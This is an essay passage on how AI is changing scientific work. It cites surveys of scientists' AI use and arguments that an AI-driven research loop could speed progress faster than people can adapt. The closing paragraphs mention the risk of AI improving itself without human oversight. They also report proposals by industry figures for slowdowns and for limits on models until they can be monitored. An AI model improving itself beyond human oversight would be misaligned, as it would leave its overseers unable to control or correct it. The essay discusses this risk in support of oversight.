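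Scientists seem to be in an intermediate position, with mostly unspectacular uses for AI now but higher expectations for the future. Nearly half of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use some form of AI every day. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics with free access to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of an average scientist's scientific messages. Yet 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

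The reported gains are smaller than Altman suggested when he wrote that scientists were already two or three times as productive. Saving seven hours in a forty-hour week makes someone about a fifth more productive. Participants in OpenAI's programme estimated that the same work would have taken them nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), but they had chosen to join the programme.

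These surveys cover scientists, who mostly use AI by choice and benefit from it, so they don't show whether an illustrator or a call-centre worker feels a break with the past. Nor does how often people use AI show whether they have got used to it. The Pew figures suggest that most Americans were at least not enthusiastic about AI in 2025.

### Progress without generations

Earlier accelerations all depended on human minds. Each cycle of Kremer's loop between people and inventions took a generation, which limited how fast change could come relative to a human lifetime.

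Davidson describes a loop in which better AI does more of the work of AI research, and more research produces better AI. Unlike growth in human research, this loop doesn't have to wait for new researchers to grow up. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, human research effort takes about eighteen years to double, while AI research effort would double every two and a half months.

The shape of the curve depends on whether each doubling of AI's ability takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as its predecessor. Any number of doublings would then fit within five years, so the curve would reach a singularity at a fixed date. There would be no such date if the doublings did not get shorter. Davidson thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, a greater speed-up than some economists considered possible.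 But experiments need computing power, which could limit progress, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

People are also still part of the loop. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and those where it isn't. Clark reports that people at Anthropic increasingly check what AI has produced instead of producing it themselves. He says they often slow the AI down, and one of their largest tasks is to work out how to avoid this. He expects AI to be able to design its own successors by December 2028.

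If that happens, the forty generations who adapted to the last thousand years will be weak evidence about the next ten years, because they adapted to changes that people made at human speed. Adams wrote that the mind "would need to jump" to keep up with a doubling every ten years. A species can no longer adapt when its environment changes faster than a critical rate. Nobody knows whether cultures have a similar limit, but if they do, a loop without people in it could exceed it in a way that earlier progress could not.

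Some of the people building AI would rather slow it down than rely on such a jump. In September 2026, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki later proposed that each company set limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such limits would tie the pace of progress to how quickly people can catch up. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply to Pachocki and wrote that the industry must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Clark also thinks a slowdown would probably be good, but says commercial and geopolitical rivalries stand in the way.
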